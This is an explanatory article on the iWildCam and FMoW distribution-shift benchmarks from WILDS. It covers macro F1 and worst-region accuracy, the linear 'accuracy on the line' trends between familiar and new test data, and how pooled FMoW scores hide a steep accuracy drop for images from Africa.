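# Accuracy by camera and by world region in the iWildCam and FMoW benchmarks

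## What do iWildCam and FMoW contain, and how are models scored on them?

iWildCam and FMoW are two collections of labeled images that researchers use to test how well an image classifier handles pictures unlike the ones it learned from. The iWildCam photos come from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild, and the task is to name the animal in the frame. FMoW is short for Functional Map of the World. Its images come from satellites, and the task is to name what a building or piece of land is for, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. Both belong to WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets that range from tumor slides to product reviews. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, introduced the benchmark, which they built with specialists who already worked with this kind of data.

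An image classifier is trained on images labeled with the right answers. An optimizer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Researchers then score the model on a test set of images that were not used in training. They usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so the two sets look much alike. In real use, the images often differ more from the training images. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to WILDS gives the example of an animal classifier that is trained on photos from one set of camera traps and then has to work on photos from new ones. Researchers call this kind of mismatch a distribution shift.

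Many comparisons summarize a model's performance with a pooled score, a single number for all cameras or all regions. Across many models, the pooled score on new images rises almost linearly with the pooled score on familiar ones, which makes the effect of the shift to new images look orderly. But a model can have a respectable pooled score and still do badly at one camera or on one continent. Whether the pooled score can hide such poor results, and how much, depends on what the two datasets contain and how the scores are calculated.

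Koh and colleagues call the source of an image its domain. In iWildCam a domain is one camera trap, and in FMoW it is a region in a particular time period. They write P_d for the distribution of images and labels in domain d, and treat the training and test data as two mixtures of the same ingredients:

P_train = Σ_d q_d(train) × P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_d(test) × P_d

The weight q_d is the share of the mixture that comes from domain d. This setup assumes that each domain stays the same between training and testing and only the weights change. Koh and colleagues call the problem domain generalization if none of the test domains appeared in training, and subpopulation shift if all of them did but in different proportions. The usual aim under subpopulation shift is to do well even on the worst domain.

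Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which standard models did much worse after the shift, so the benchmark is not a random sample of real-world shifts. They left out others they examined, including one of driving scenes and one of police stops, because the drop was small or had a cause other than the shift. The gaps in iWildCam and FMoW are large partly because of this selection.

### iWildCam: 323 cameras

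iWildCam contains 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps in several countries, supplied by the Wildlife Conservation Society. Each photo has one of 182 labels. About a third are labeled "empty", meaning that no animal is in the photo. The next most common labels are the ocellated turkey (8%), the great curassow (another large bird, 6%) and the impala (4%). The ten most common labels, including "empty", cover about 69% of the photos. The other 172 labels share the rest, so most species are rare in the dataset.

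To create the shift, Koh and colleagues randomly assigned whole cameras, rather than single photos, to the training set (243 cameras), validation set (32) and test set (48). The validation set is used to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training, so that nobody tunes a model on the test images. The researchers also held back some photos from the 243 training cameras, all taken on different days from the training photos.

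A camera trap takes a short burst of photos when something moves. Koh and colleagues kept each burst within a single split, since otherwise a model could train on one frame and be tested on a nearly identical one. The scoring still treats each photo separately, so an animal that appears in several frames counts several times. They also removed test photos of any species absent from the training set. The labels have some errors. Some ecologists label every frame in a burst with the animal that triggered it, even frames that are dark or empty, while others label frame by frame. These errors limit the score any model can reach, though Koh and colleagues note that they affect familiar and new cameras equally.

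### FMoW: five regions, sixteen years

Koh and colleagues adapted FMoW from a larger dataset of satellite images from more than 200 countries, which Christie and colleagues published in 2018. Each image has one of 62 labels for the use of the building or land. The WILDS version groups the images by year and by region, with sixteen years and five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) making 80 domains. The number of images varies widely by region, and Africa and Oceania have the fewest.

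In FMoW, the shift is between time periods. Models train on images from 2002–2013 and are mainly tested on images from 2016–2018, with the years between used for validation. Each range excludes its final year, so *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) counts eleven training years, three validation years and two test years. That paper added unlabeled images to both datasets but did not change the labeled images or the scoring, so scores from before and after the update are comparable.

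| Set | iWildCam: source | iWildCam: images | FMoW: years | FMoW: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 cameras | 129,809 | 2002–2013 | 76,863 |
| Validation, in-distribution | training cameras, other days | 7,314 | 2002–2013 | 11,483 |
| Test, in-distribution | training cameras, other days | 8,154 | 2002–2013 | 11,327 |
| Validation, out-of-distribution | 32 new cameras | 14,961 | 2013–2016 | 19,915 |
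| Test, out-of-distribution | 48 new cameras | 42,791 | 2016–2018 | 22,108 |
| Total | 323 cameras | 203,029 | 16 years | 141,696 |

The labeled FMoW benchmark has 141,696 images. In their paper's overview of datasets, Koh and colleagues list 523,846, which is the size of the full color-image collection they drew on.

### Familiar and new test images

The in-distribution (ID) test set contains images from the same conditions as the training set, while the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set contains images from the new conditions. Researchers run the same trained model on both, and the difference between the two scores is a first estimate of how much the shift lowers the model's performance.

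The ID test sets match the training data in different ways. In iWildCam, the ID photos come from the same cameras as the training photos, so they show places and angles the model was trained on, and probably the same animals. In FMoW, the ID images come from the same years as the training images but from different places, because no location in the training set appears in either test set. The FMoW ID test therefore requires some generalization to new buildings.

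The OOD tests differ even more. All 48 test cameras in iWildCam are new, so the training data doesn't show their backgrounds or which species tend to walk past them. In FMoW, every test region also appears in the training data, but the dates are new. FMoW therefore combines domain generalization across time with a subpopulation problem across regions.

In FMoW, a researcher can compare accuracy for a region such as Africa between the ID and OOD test sets. This isn't possible for a single camera in iWildCam's OOD test set, because the camera is absent from training and so has no ID score. Researchers can only compare its accuracy with that of other new cameras, or of the training cameras as a group.

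Some of the gap between the in-distribution and OOD scores may not come from the shift. The two test sets hold different images, and the OOD images might be harder even for a model trained on the new conditions. To check for this, Koh and colleagues use a mixed-to-test comparison, in which they replace part of the training set with data from the test conditions, keep its total size the same, and score the new model on the same test images. If the score recovers, the gap came from the shift rather than from harder images.

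Koh and colleagues ran this control on FMoW but not on iWildCam. They reasoned that with so many cameras assigned at random, the new ones should be about as hard as the old ones. That reasoning is fair for a large number of cameras, but 48 is not very many when cameras differ as much as these do. Koh and colleagues concede that the variation between cameras is substantial and that running the control would be useful. The evidence for the iWildCam gap is therefore somewhat weaker than the evidence for the FMoW gap.

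For every score in the original benchmark, Koh and colleagues chose the model's settings, and when to stop training, by its performance on the OOD validation set. They point out that this slightly lowers the ID scores and so slightly understates the gaps. The validation set is also an inexact substitute for the test set, because the two are out-of-distribution to each other, as Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) observe in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*. The two sets contain different cameras in iWildCam and different years in FMoW.

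### Accuracy, macro F1 and worst-region accuracy

Pooled accuracy is the simplest score, the share of all test images that the model labels correctly:

accuracy = correct images / all images

It ignores where an image came from, so it is automatically a weighted average. If region r supplies n_r of the n test images, then

pooled accuracy = Σ_r (n_r / n) × accuracy in region r

A region with few images has little effect on pooled accuracy. If a region supplies a tenth of the images and its accuracy falls from 60% to 30% while accuracy elsewhere stays the same, pooled accuracy falls by three points. That could be mistaken for a mild decline in every region.

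For iWildCam the main score is macro F1, which starts from each species separately. Take one species and count three things: true positives (TP), photos of that species which the model labels correctly; false positives (FP), photos of something else which the model gives that label; and false negatives (FN), photos of the species which the model labels as something else. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

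recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the model's "impala" labels that are right. Recall is the share of actual impala photos that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low, so a model cannot get a good F1 for impalas by calling everything an impala. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the K classes in the test set:

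macro F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class K) / K

Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 for iWildCam because rare and endangered species are often the most important to monitor, while common species fill most of the photos. The original iWildCam 2020 competition had focused on average accuracy. Macro F1 gives the "empty" label, which covers a third of the images, the same weight as any other class.

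An invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. Of 100 photos, 90 show impalas and 10 show caracals, a kind of wild cat. Model A labels every photo "impala". Model B correctly labels 8 of the 10 caracals but also labels 12 impalas as caracals.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct photos | 90 | 78 + 8 = 86 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| F1 for impala | 180 / 190 = 0.95 | 156 / 170 = 0.92 |
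| F1 for caracal | 0 | 16 / 30 = 0.53 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Model B makes four more mistakes than Model A, so its accuracy is lower, but its macro F1 is much higher. Both scores are valid, because Model A is useless to anyone who studies caracals, while a ranger who wants a rough count of impalas might reasonably prefer it.

Macro F1 also falls more than accuracy on the real data. When Koh and colleagues moved their standard iWildCam models from the ID test set to the OOD test set, average accuracy fell about four points, from 75.7% to 71.6%, while macro F1 fell 16 points, from 47.0 to 31.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Readers of published iWildCam results therefore need to check which score is used, including in the straight-line plots, which use macro F1 for iWildCam and accuracy for FMoW.

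Macro F1 averages only over the classes present in a given test set. A rare species may appear at the training cameras but at none of the 48 new ones, so the ID and OOD figures can average over somewhat different sets of animals. Macro F1 also gives a species with a handful of photos the same weight as one with thousands, so a few guesses on a rare species can shift the overall score.

For FMoW, Koh and colleagues report pooled accuracy together with worst-region accuracy:

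worst-region accuracy = the lowest of the five regional accuracies

Pooled accuracy measures how well a model carries over to later years, and worst-region accuracy tests whether it does so everywhere. The stated reason for using worst-region accuracy is that some regions have less data than others, and a model for global monitoring should work well there too. Irie and colleagues follow the original benchmark in treating worst-region accuracy as the main FMoW score and pooled accuracy as secondary. The score alone does not identify the worst region, which can change from one model or test set to another. It also does not show how the model does in the other four regions, where accuracy could be nearly as low or much higher.

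The two headline scores thus group the data differently. Worst-region accuracy is a score by domain, or at least by region. Macro F1 is a score by species, and it pools the cameras, so caracals missed at different cameras go into the same count. If Model B's 100 photos came from two cameras, 50 from each, its 14 mistakes might be split evenly, for 86% accuracy at both cameras, or all fall at one, for 72% there and 100% at the other. Macro F1 would be 0.73 in either case.

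The official iWildCam score includes no per-camera figure, even though cameras define the distribution shift. Each photo comes with its camera's identifier, so a researcher who has a model's predictions can calculate its accuracy for each camera. A per-camera macro F1 is harder to interpret. Irie and colleagues found that single cameras hold between 1 and 24 of the 182 classes, so the average would cover only a few species, and different ones at each camera. The number of photos per camera also varies enormously.

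### Four ways to train a model

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with three methods that use the domain labels to make a model more robust to a shift. All four reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability.

- Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the ordinary method, and it minimizes the average loss over all training images. The WILDS software simply shuffles the images for it and takes no account of domains.
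- CORAL adds a penalty when the model's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before the final decision, have different means and covariances in different domains. The hope is that a photo's features will then depend less on which camera took it.
- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a penalty when the best simple classifier on top of those features differs from one domain to the next. It aims for features that support the same decision rule everywhere.
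- Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the loss on whichever training domain currently has the highest loss, in place of the average.

All four started from a ResNet-50 for iWildCam and a DenseNet-121 for FMoW. Both are standard image models, already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labeled photos. Koh and colleagues trained each of the four with three different random seeds and reported the average and standard deviation.

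In the WILDS implementation, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO also differ from ERM by sampling every domain equally often, so they draw as often from a camera with a few dozen photos as from one with thousands. This sampling changes what a model learns, even without the penalties.

For these three methods, Koh and colleagues treated each camera as a domain on iWildCam and each year as a domain on FMoW. Group DRO on FMoW therefore optimized for the worst training year, not for the worst-region score.

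## How closely do pooled scores on new data follow scores on familiar data?

One model's drop from ID to OOD score gives little idea of whether a model with a higher ID score will also have a higher OOD score. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for a relationship between the two scores across more than 3,000 models trained on several datasets, including FMoW and iWildCam. For each dataset, they kept the source of training images the same and varied almost everything else, including the type and size of the model, the random seed, the optimizer and the amount of training data. They plotted each model as a point, with its ID score on the horizontal axis and its OOD score on the vertical axis, and fitted a straight line through the points.

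The axes use the probit scale, which replaces each score p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point that has a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left.

| Score | Position on the probit scale |
|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1.28 |
| 99% | 2.33 |

The ten points from 50% to 60% take up 0.25 on the probit scale, while the nine points from 90% to 99% take up 1.05. This stretching helps because a straight line continues past 0 and 100%, where ordinary scores stop. It only improves a fit that is already good. On two other image datasets, Miller and colleagues got an R² of 0.98 with ordinary axes and about 1.0 with probit axes. R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 when every point lies on the line.

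### FMoW: a tight line in accuracy

For FMoW, Miller and colleagues plotted pooled accuracy on new data against accuracy on familiar data for 162 models, and a line fit with an R² of 0.984. They left out models below 10% accuracy, whose scores are mostly noise. A line also fits well when worst-region accuracy replaces pooled accuracy on new data.

To find out what could move a model off the line, they took three kinds of model of very different quality: a random forest (an older method in which many decision trees vote), a simple classifier built on random image features, and a ResNet. They varied the settings of each, such as the number of trees or the depth of the network, and scored the ResNets after each of 70 passes through the training data. They also retrained all three on random subsets of 1,000 to 50,000 of the 76,863 training images. All of these changes moved models along the same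 line, with an R² above 0.99 in each experiment. A ResNet halfway through training, or one trained on too few images, thus has about the same OOD accuracy as any other model with the same ID accuracy.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, refitted the FMoW line to 161 neural networks from the same collection. They got an R² of 0.998 and published the slope and intercept:

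Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = 0.952 × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.163

Converted back to ordinary percentages, the line gives these values:

| ID accuracy | On the probit scale | After applying the line | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.52 | −0.66 | 25% |
| 45% | −0.13 | −0.28 | 39% |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 53% |

Scores on the later images follow scores on familiar images along a predictable line, but over this range they are roughly five to seven points lower, even for the better models.

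R² also depends on how much the models differ in accuracy. If their OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the probit scale, an R² of 0.984 means the line typically misses by about two percentage points for a model near 50%. At an R² of 0.998, the typical miss would be under one point. Because the line was fitted to a collection that includes very bad models, a high R² does not guarantee that it can distinguish two good models a point apart.

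Miller and colleagues conjecture that any FMoW model trained by ERM will land within one percentage point of the line, and they regard their experiments as evidence for this, not proof. They also explain how to build an exception. If half of the answers from the 60% model in the table are replaced with random picks from the 62 labels, its ID accuracy falls to 30.8% and its OOD accuracy to 27.4%. This is slightly above the 26.1% OOD accuracy that the line gives for that ID accuracy. Nobody would use such a model, but it shows that the trend is an observed regularity in the models people train and is not mathematically necessary.

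### iWildCam: a looser line in macro F1

The iWildCam plot uses macro F1 on both axes. Miller and colleagues trained each of ten network architectures both from a version pretrained on ImageNet and from scratch, with random initial weights. The 66 pretrained models gave an R² of 0.881. The 63 trained from scratch gave 0.536, so the line leaves almost half of their variation unexplained.

The test images also differ from those in the standard benchmark. To screen out empty frames labeled with an animal, Miller and colleagues kept a frame only if its label was "empty" or if MegaDetector, an existing program that finds animals in camera-trap photos, made a detection with a confidence of at least 0.95. They used this filter only for scoring and trained on the usual photos and labels. The filter raised R² by only one or two hundredths, so it does not explain the trend. Because of the filter, though,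 the plotted scores are not directly comparable with the macro F1 figures that Koh and colleagues reported.

Much of the looseness probably comes from measurement error. Many species have ten or fewer photos in the test set, and macro F1 gives them as much weight as common species. Miller and colleagues estimate the uncertainty for a species with n photos from the 95% interval for a coin that lands heads in half of n tosses. The margin is about 31 points in either direction with ten photos and about three with a thousand. They average these margins over the species and divide by the square root of the number of species, which treats the errors for different species as independent. They admit that this is not quite right, and that the margins may be somewhat pessimistic. Pooled accuracy on FMoW can be measured much more precisely, with a margin of about one point on 11,327 ID test images.

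Among models trained without weight decay (a setting explained below), all the error bars cross the fitted line except those for AlexNet, an old and fairly weak network, when it is trained from scratch. Much of the scatter around the line could therefore be noise.

Bursts of near-identical photos may make the noise worse than these margins suggest, since ten frames of one impala carry less information than ten separate impalas. Miller and colleagues simulated this effect while studying a dataset of tissue slides. They filled a large test set with altered copies of a few pictures of airplanes and cats. The R² of the linear fit was as low as 0.66 with only one or two original pictures per class, but reached 0.94 with hundreds. Filling the training set with copies weakened the fit much less. They did not repeat the simulation with camera-trap photos, so it only suggests what might happen in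 iWildCam.

On iWildCam, the way a model is trained also affects which line it falls on, so noise does not explain everything. Pretrained models score higher than models trained from scratch on both test sets, and they fall on a separate line. On FMoW, the two groups share one line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet, which shows objects from many angles, may help a model handle a new camera's viewpoint. Satellite images are always taken from above, so this would help less on FMoW. They did not test this conjecture.

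Weight decay penalizes large internal numbers during training and so favors simpler models. Pretrained iWildCam models with some weight decay also appear to lie above the line formed by those with none. For models trained from scratch, the error bars are too wide to tell. The models with the highest macro F1 on both test sets used no weight decay, so a position above the line does not make a model the best choice.

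### The choice of familiar photos

A change in the benchmark provides the clearest evidence about what the iWildCam line depends on. In version 1.0 of the dataset, Koh and colleagues split photos from the training cameras at random between the training set and the ID test set, so frames from the same burst could appear in both. Version 2.0, which the main plot uses, splits those photos by date. Both versions measure OOD performance in the same way.

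When Miller and colleagues repeated their experiment on version 1.0, the relation largely disappeared. The pretrained models formed a nearly vertical band, with ID scores bunched at the high end and OOD scores spread widely. A likely reason is that a model could do well on an ID photo because it had trained on the frame taken a moment earlier. Almost any pretrained model can do this, so ID scores no longer showed which models could recognize an impala somewhere new.

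Besides the different split, the version 1.0 runs used smaller images, slightly different training settings and no MegaDetector filter. Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause. The filter can't account for much, because it changed the fit on version 2.0 very little, but the smaller images are harder to rule out.

A linear trend is thus partly a property of the ID test set. If that set is too similar to the training photos, its scores stop being useful for predicting accuracy on new cameras. The date split reduces this problem, but an empty clearing looks much the same at noon on consecutive days, and Miller and colleagues note that some near-duplicates of this kind remain. This is less of a problem in FMoW because its ID test images show places that are absent from the training set, which may be one reason for its tighter fit.

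### A simple model that produces a line

Older theory typically limits how far apart ID and OOD accuracy can be, using some measure of the distance between the two sets of data. Models could scatter freely within that limit, so the theory doesn't predict a line like the one for FMoW. Miller and colleagues therefore built a simple mathematical case in which a line does appear.

There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, equally common in both the familiar and the new data. Each example x is a list of d numbers. In the familiar data these numbers follow a bell curve centered on μ for one class and on −μ for the other, with the same spread σ in every direction. The new data has a different center and spread:

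μ′ = αμ + βΔ

σ′ = γσ

The factor α shrinks or stretches the old center, γ changes the spread, and Δ is a random direction of length 1. The classifier is linear: it computes a weighted sum of the d numbers, with weights θ, and picks a class by the sign of the sum. On familiar data its accuracy is

Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ))

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probit transform cancels the Φ. Working out the new accuracy in the same way gives

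Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term is the classifier's deviation from it, and it depends on how well θ lines up with Δ. If θ was chosen without knowledge of Δ, the two are nearly at right angles when d is large, and the deviation almost vanishes. The theorem puts a limit on it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation is no larger than

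(β/γσ) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

If β/γσ is 1 and δ is 5%, then with 100 numbers per example the limit is 0.27 on the probit scale, or about 11 percentage points for a model near 50% accuracy. With 100,000 numbers per example, the limit is 0.009, or about a third of a percentage point.

The line depends mainly on the assumption that the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned. Miller and colleagues describe several ways to break it. An adversary who knows θ can choose Δ to hurt that particular classifier. Pretraining on other data can supply information about Δ and lift a model above the line, which is consistent with the separate line for pretrained models on iWildCam. Changing the shape of the spread, rather than its size, also breaks the line. They tested this last case on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. R² was 0.93 when they added noise with the same shape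 of spread as the images, and 0.44 when the noise was equal in all directions.

This model differs greatly from the two datasets, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. It has two classes, while FMoW has 62 and iWildCam has 182. Its line passes through 50% on both axes, while the fitted FMoW line gives about 44% OOD accuracy at 50% ID accuracy. It also assumes no label shift (a change in how common each class is), but new cameras photograph different mixes of animals. The theorem concerns accuracy, so it gives no direct reason to expect a linear trend in macro F1.

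### Later tests

Baek and colleagues also refitted iWildCam, this time using accuracy. They pooled 157 models, 81 of them pretrained, and found an R² of 0.738. They count anything up to 0.75 as weak, so they classify iWildCam as having no linear trend, although Miller and colleagues had classified it as having one. Baek and colleagues say that they chose the cutoffs only to sort their examples, and that the strength of the trend is a matter of degree. They also report that pretrained models and models trained from scratch followed the same trend in accuracy. The separate lines in macro F1 may therefore be related to rare species, which barely affect accuracy, but neither paper settles this.

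Baek and colleagues mainly wanted to predict OOD accuracy without labels. They define the agreement of two models as the share of images to which both give the same label, right or wrong, so calculating it requires no correct labels. They plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement for pairs of neural networks, again on probit axes. Where OOD accuracy plotted against ID accuracy formed a tight line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A researcher can then fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

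| | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| R², accuracy | 0.998 | 0.738 |
| R², agreement | 0.995 | 0.424 |
| Slope and intercept, accuracy | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.700, −0.037 |
| Slope and intercept, agreement | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.411, −0.094 |
| Average error of the best version of the method | 1.30 points | 4.95 points |

For an FMoW model with 60% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimate of 55% and the accuracy line gives 53%. For an iWildCam model at 75%, the estimates are 57% and 67%. The best version of the method does better than this simple conversion because it also uses each model's own agreement with the others, but its average error on iWildCam is still about five points, larger than the four-point drop in accuracy that Koh and colleagues measured there. The low R² for agreement can at least warn users that the estimates may be unreliable, and it requires no labels from the new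 cameras.

Newer work has mostly used accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lists FMoW among the shifts on which large pretrained models also show a linear trend in accuracy. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports accuracy on both benchmarks and macro F1 on iWildCam, but it measures the effect of the shift as a drop in accuracy. The evidence for a linear trend in macro F1 on iWildCam therefore still comes mainly from the 129 models that Miller and colleagues fitted in 2021.

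Other researchers have questioned how much a line can establish, partly because the pattern may depend on which models are plotted. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) also measured accuracy, using the tissue-slide dataset from WILDS. They found that OOD accuracy could fall as ID accuracy rose within a single training run. The pattern was clearer when they trained sets of models to rely on different image features. It vanished when they plotted only ordinary models trained for a fixed time and mixed all the pretraining seeds together. This criticism applies only partly to the FMoW experiments, because Miller and colleagues scored ResNets throughout training. However, they did not deliberately train models to use different features, and a small reversal within one run would be hard to see on a plot that spans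 a wide range of accuracies.

The linear trend may also depend on the choice of test data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the trend to benchmarks that lack harmful changes in spurious correlations, the unreliable cues that a model can use as shortcuts. A camera's background could be such a cue. If one waterhole appears mostly with impalas, a model can learn to label any photo of that waterhole "impala". The cue is usually missing at a new camera, which lowers scores without necessarily changing how the models rank. The ranking would be more likely to reverse if the new camera showed a similar waterhole with mostly zebras.

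Pooling can hide reversals of this kind. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches an OOD test set for images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. The researchers tried it on Terra Incognita, another camera-trap dataset, using three cameras for training and a fourth for testing. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 over all the test photos, but −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000, about 16% of the test set. Many photos in the subset showed bobcats that were partly hidden or lit by infrared, while the photos left out tended to show them in daylight and in the middle of the frame.

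The search often finds a negative correlation, which is unsurprising because it looks for one. But Salaudeen and colleagues checked the selected photos on models that had played no part in the search, and random selections of photos kept the positive trend. The most misclassified photos gave a correlation near zero, so the selected photos were not simply the hardest ones. Salaudeen and colleagues did not run the search on FMoW or iWildCam, but their Terra Incognita result shows that a strong pooled trend can coexist with a reversal on many of the photos from a single camera.

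## How far does accuracy in Africa fall behind other regions?

The standard FMoW model, a DenseNet-121 that Koh and colleagues trained by ERM, averaged 59.7% accuracy on the ID test set and 53.0% on the OOD test set. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted gives an OOD accuracy of 52.8% for that ID accuracy, so the model is almost exactly on the trend. Its accuracies in individual regions look very different from these pooled scores. The table lists them in percent, with the standard deviation over the three runs in parentheses.

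| Region | ID test, 2002–2013 | OOD test, 2016–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9 (1.19) | 55.4 (0.95) | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 (0.81) | 55.6 (0.53) | −2.8 |
| Africa | 69.1 (2.64) | 32.3 (1.25) | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 (0.35) | 55.7 (0.48) | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9 (0.53) | 59.1 (0.85) | −10.8 |
| All images | 59.7 (0.65) | 53.0 (0.55) | −6.7 |

On the later images, Africa is 23 points behind Asia, the next-lowest region, while the other four regions are within four points of each other. But on images from the training years (the ID column), Africa is one of the two best regions, less than a point behind Oceania, and Europe scores lowest. Checking the model by region before using it on new images would have given reason to worry about Europe and Asia, but not Africa.

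Published figures for the drop vary because researchers subtract from different starting points. Koh and colleagues report that worst-region accuracy falls 26.0 points, from 58.3% to 32.3%, but the worst region is Europe or Asia on the earlier images and Africa on the later ones. (The 58.3% is slightly below Europe's 58.4%, presumably because Europe was not the lowest region in every run.) Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, describe a drop of 30 points, roughly the gap between pooled ID accuracy and African OOD accuracy in the models they tested. Africa's own accuracy falls further than either figure, by 36.8 points, from 69.1% to 32.3%.

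### How firm are the African figures?

The 32.3% figure is fairly reliable. Accuracy in Africa varied by little more than a percentage point between runs, and the OOD test set has about 2,500 African images (estimated below), which gives a 95% sampling margin of about two points. Other models do about as badly. Li and colleagues measured 33% for a DenseNet from the benchmark and 31% for DPN-68, a network with a different design. Africa was also generally the worst region for the much larger collection of models that Miller and colleagues tested.

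The WILDS paper gives slightly different numbers in different places. Its opening figure, in both the ICML version and the longer version, gives 32.8% for Africa and 55.3% for the Americas. The results tables in both versions give 32.3% for the worst region, and the longer version's regional table gives 55.7% for the Americas. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations between runs.

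How the model is trained matters more. Irie and colleagues found that minor changes to the training settings raised the FMoW baseline by a relatively large margin, so 32.3% reflects one training recipe rather than ERM in general. The gap between pooled and worst-region accuracy may change less than accuracy itself. In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) report an ERM baseline with 67.1% pooled accuracy and 47.6% in the worst region, a gap of 19.5 points, compared with 20.7 in the original benchmark. Their best method, which also uses each image's coordinates, reaches 55.8% in the worst region.

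Li and colleagues also report the average cross-entropy loss, which is even worse for Africa. For each image, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so lower is better. Their DenseNet averaged 2.78 on ID validation images, 3.50 on the OOD test set and 5.41 on the African part of that set. A model that gave all 62 labels equal probability would score ln 62, or 4.13. The DenseNet's loss on African images is higher than that, even though it labels a third of them correctly, far more than such a model would. It must therefore be giving the correct label almost no probability on many of the images it gets wrong, which makes its confidence in a label a poor warning that the label might be wrong.

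The 69.1% on familiar years is harder to pin down. Koh and colleagues show the number of images per region only as a bar chart, but the pooled score puts a ceiling on the African count. Africa and Oceania both score close to 70%, so the more images they supply, the further they pull the pooled score above the other three regions. Even if every other image came from Europe, the lowest-scoring region, the two could supply at most about 12% of the ID test set before the pooled score passed 59.7%:

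(59.7 − 58.4) / (69.1 − 58.4) ≈ 0.12

That is about 1,400 of the 11,327 images for Africa and Oceania together. The real number is probably much lower, because Asia and the Americas supply many images and accuracy is higher there than in Europe. If half of the remaining images came from Europe and a quarter each from Asia and the Americas, Africa and Oceania would together make up about 4% of the test set, or fewer than 500 images.

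With 500 African images, the 95% sampling margin around 69.1% would be about four points in either direction, and with 100 it would be about nine. The true margin is somewhat wider because several test images can show the same building. The original dataset contains series of images of the same places taken at different times, and the WILDS version treats each image as a separate example. The standard deviation between runs, 2.64 points, is the largest in the table. It reflects only differences in training, since all three runs used the same test images. The other three training methods also score between 69% and 70% on familiar African images, but this is only weak support for the 69.1% figure because they were tested on the same images too.

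Africa's place among the top two regions is somewhat uncertain, because with a nine-point margin of error it could be level with the Americas. The large drop is not in doubt, because sampling error would have to inflate the 69.1% by more than 30 points to explain it.

### What pooling does to the African result

A region that loses more than half of its accuracy ought to be easy to notice. It barely shows in the pooled score because Africa supplies few of the images. The regional accuracies make it possible to estimate how few. Outside Africa, most OOD test images come from Asia, Europe and the Americas, where accuracy is between 55.4% and 55.7%, and the small number from Oceania raises the average slightly. Taking 55.7% as the average outside Africa, and writing s for Africa's share of the test set,

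53.0 = s × 32.3 + (1 − s) × 55.7

s = (55.7 − 53.0) / (55.7 − 32.3) = 2.7 / 23.4 ≈ 0.115

Africa therefore supplies roughly a ninth of the OOD test set, or about 2,500 of its 22,108 images. This estimate changes little with the assumed average. An average of 55.4% gives a share of 10%. If Oceania made up a tenth of the non-African images, which is probably too many, the average would be about 56% and Africa's share between 12% and 13%. Images with the region label "Other" complicate the estimate slightly, because *Chaos Is a LADDER* notes that they count toward pooled accuracy but not toward worst-region accuracy.

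Raising accuracy in Africa from 32.3% to the level of the other regions would raise pooled accuracy only from 53.0% to 55.7%. Improving each of the other four regions by about three points would produce the same gain, with Africa still at 32.3%. If the model got every African image wrong and its accuracy elsewhere stayed the same, pooled accuracy would still be about 49%.

Africa nevertheless accounts for much of the measured effect of the shift. Pooled accuracy falls by 6.7 points from the ID test set to the OOD test set. Without Africa, the ID score would be at most 59.7%, because accuracy in Africa is above average in that set, and the OOD score would be about 55.7%. Accuracy in the rest of the world therefore falls by at most four points. The very large fall in Africa, which has a ninth of the OOD images, adds at least 2.7 points to the pooled decline.

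The weights depend on where the dataset's creators found labeled buildings, and they barely reflect how many people live in a region or who might use the model. If each region counted equally, the drop in average accuracy would be almost 12 points (from 63.5% to 51.6%) instead of 6.7.

### The final year

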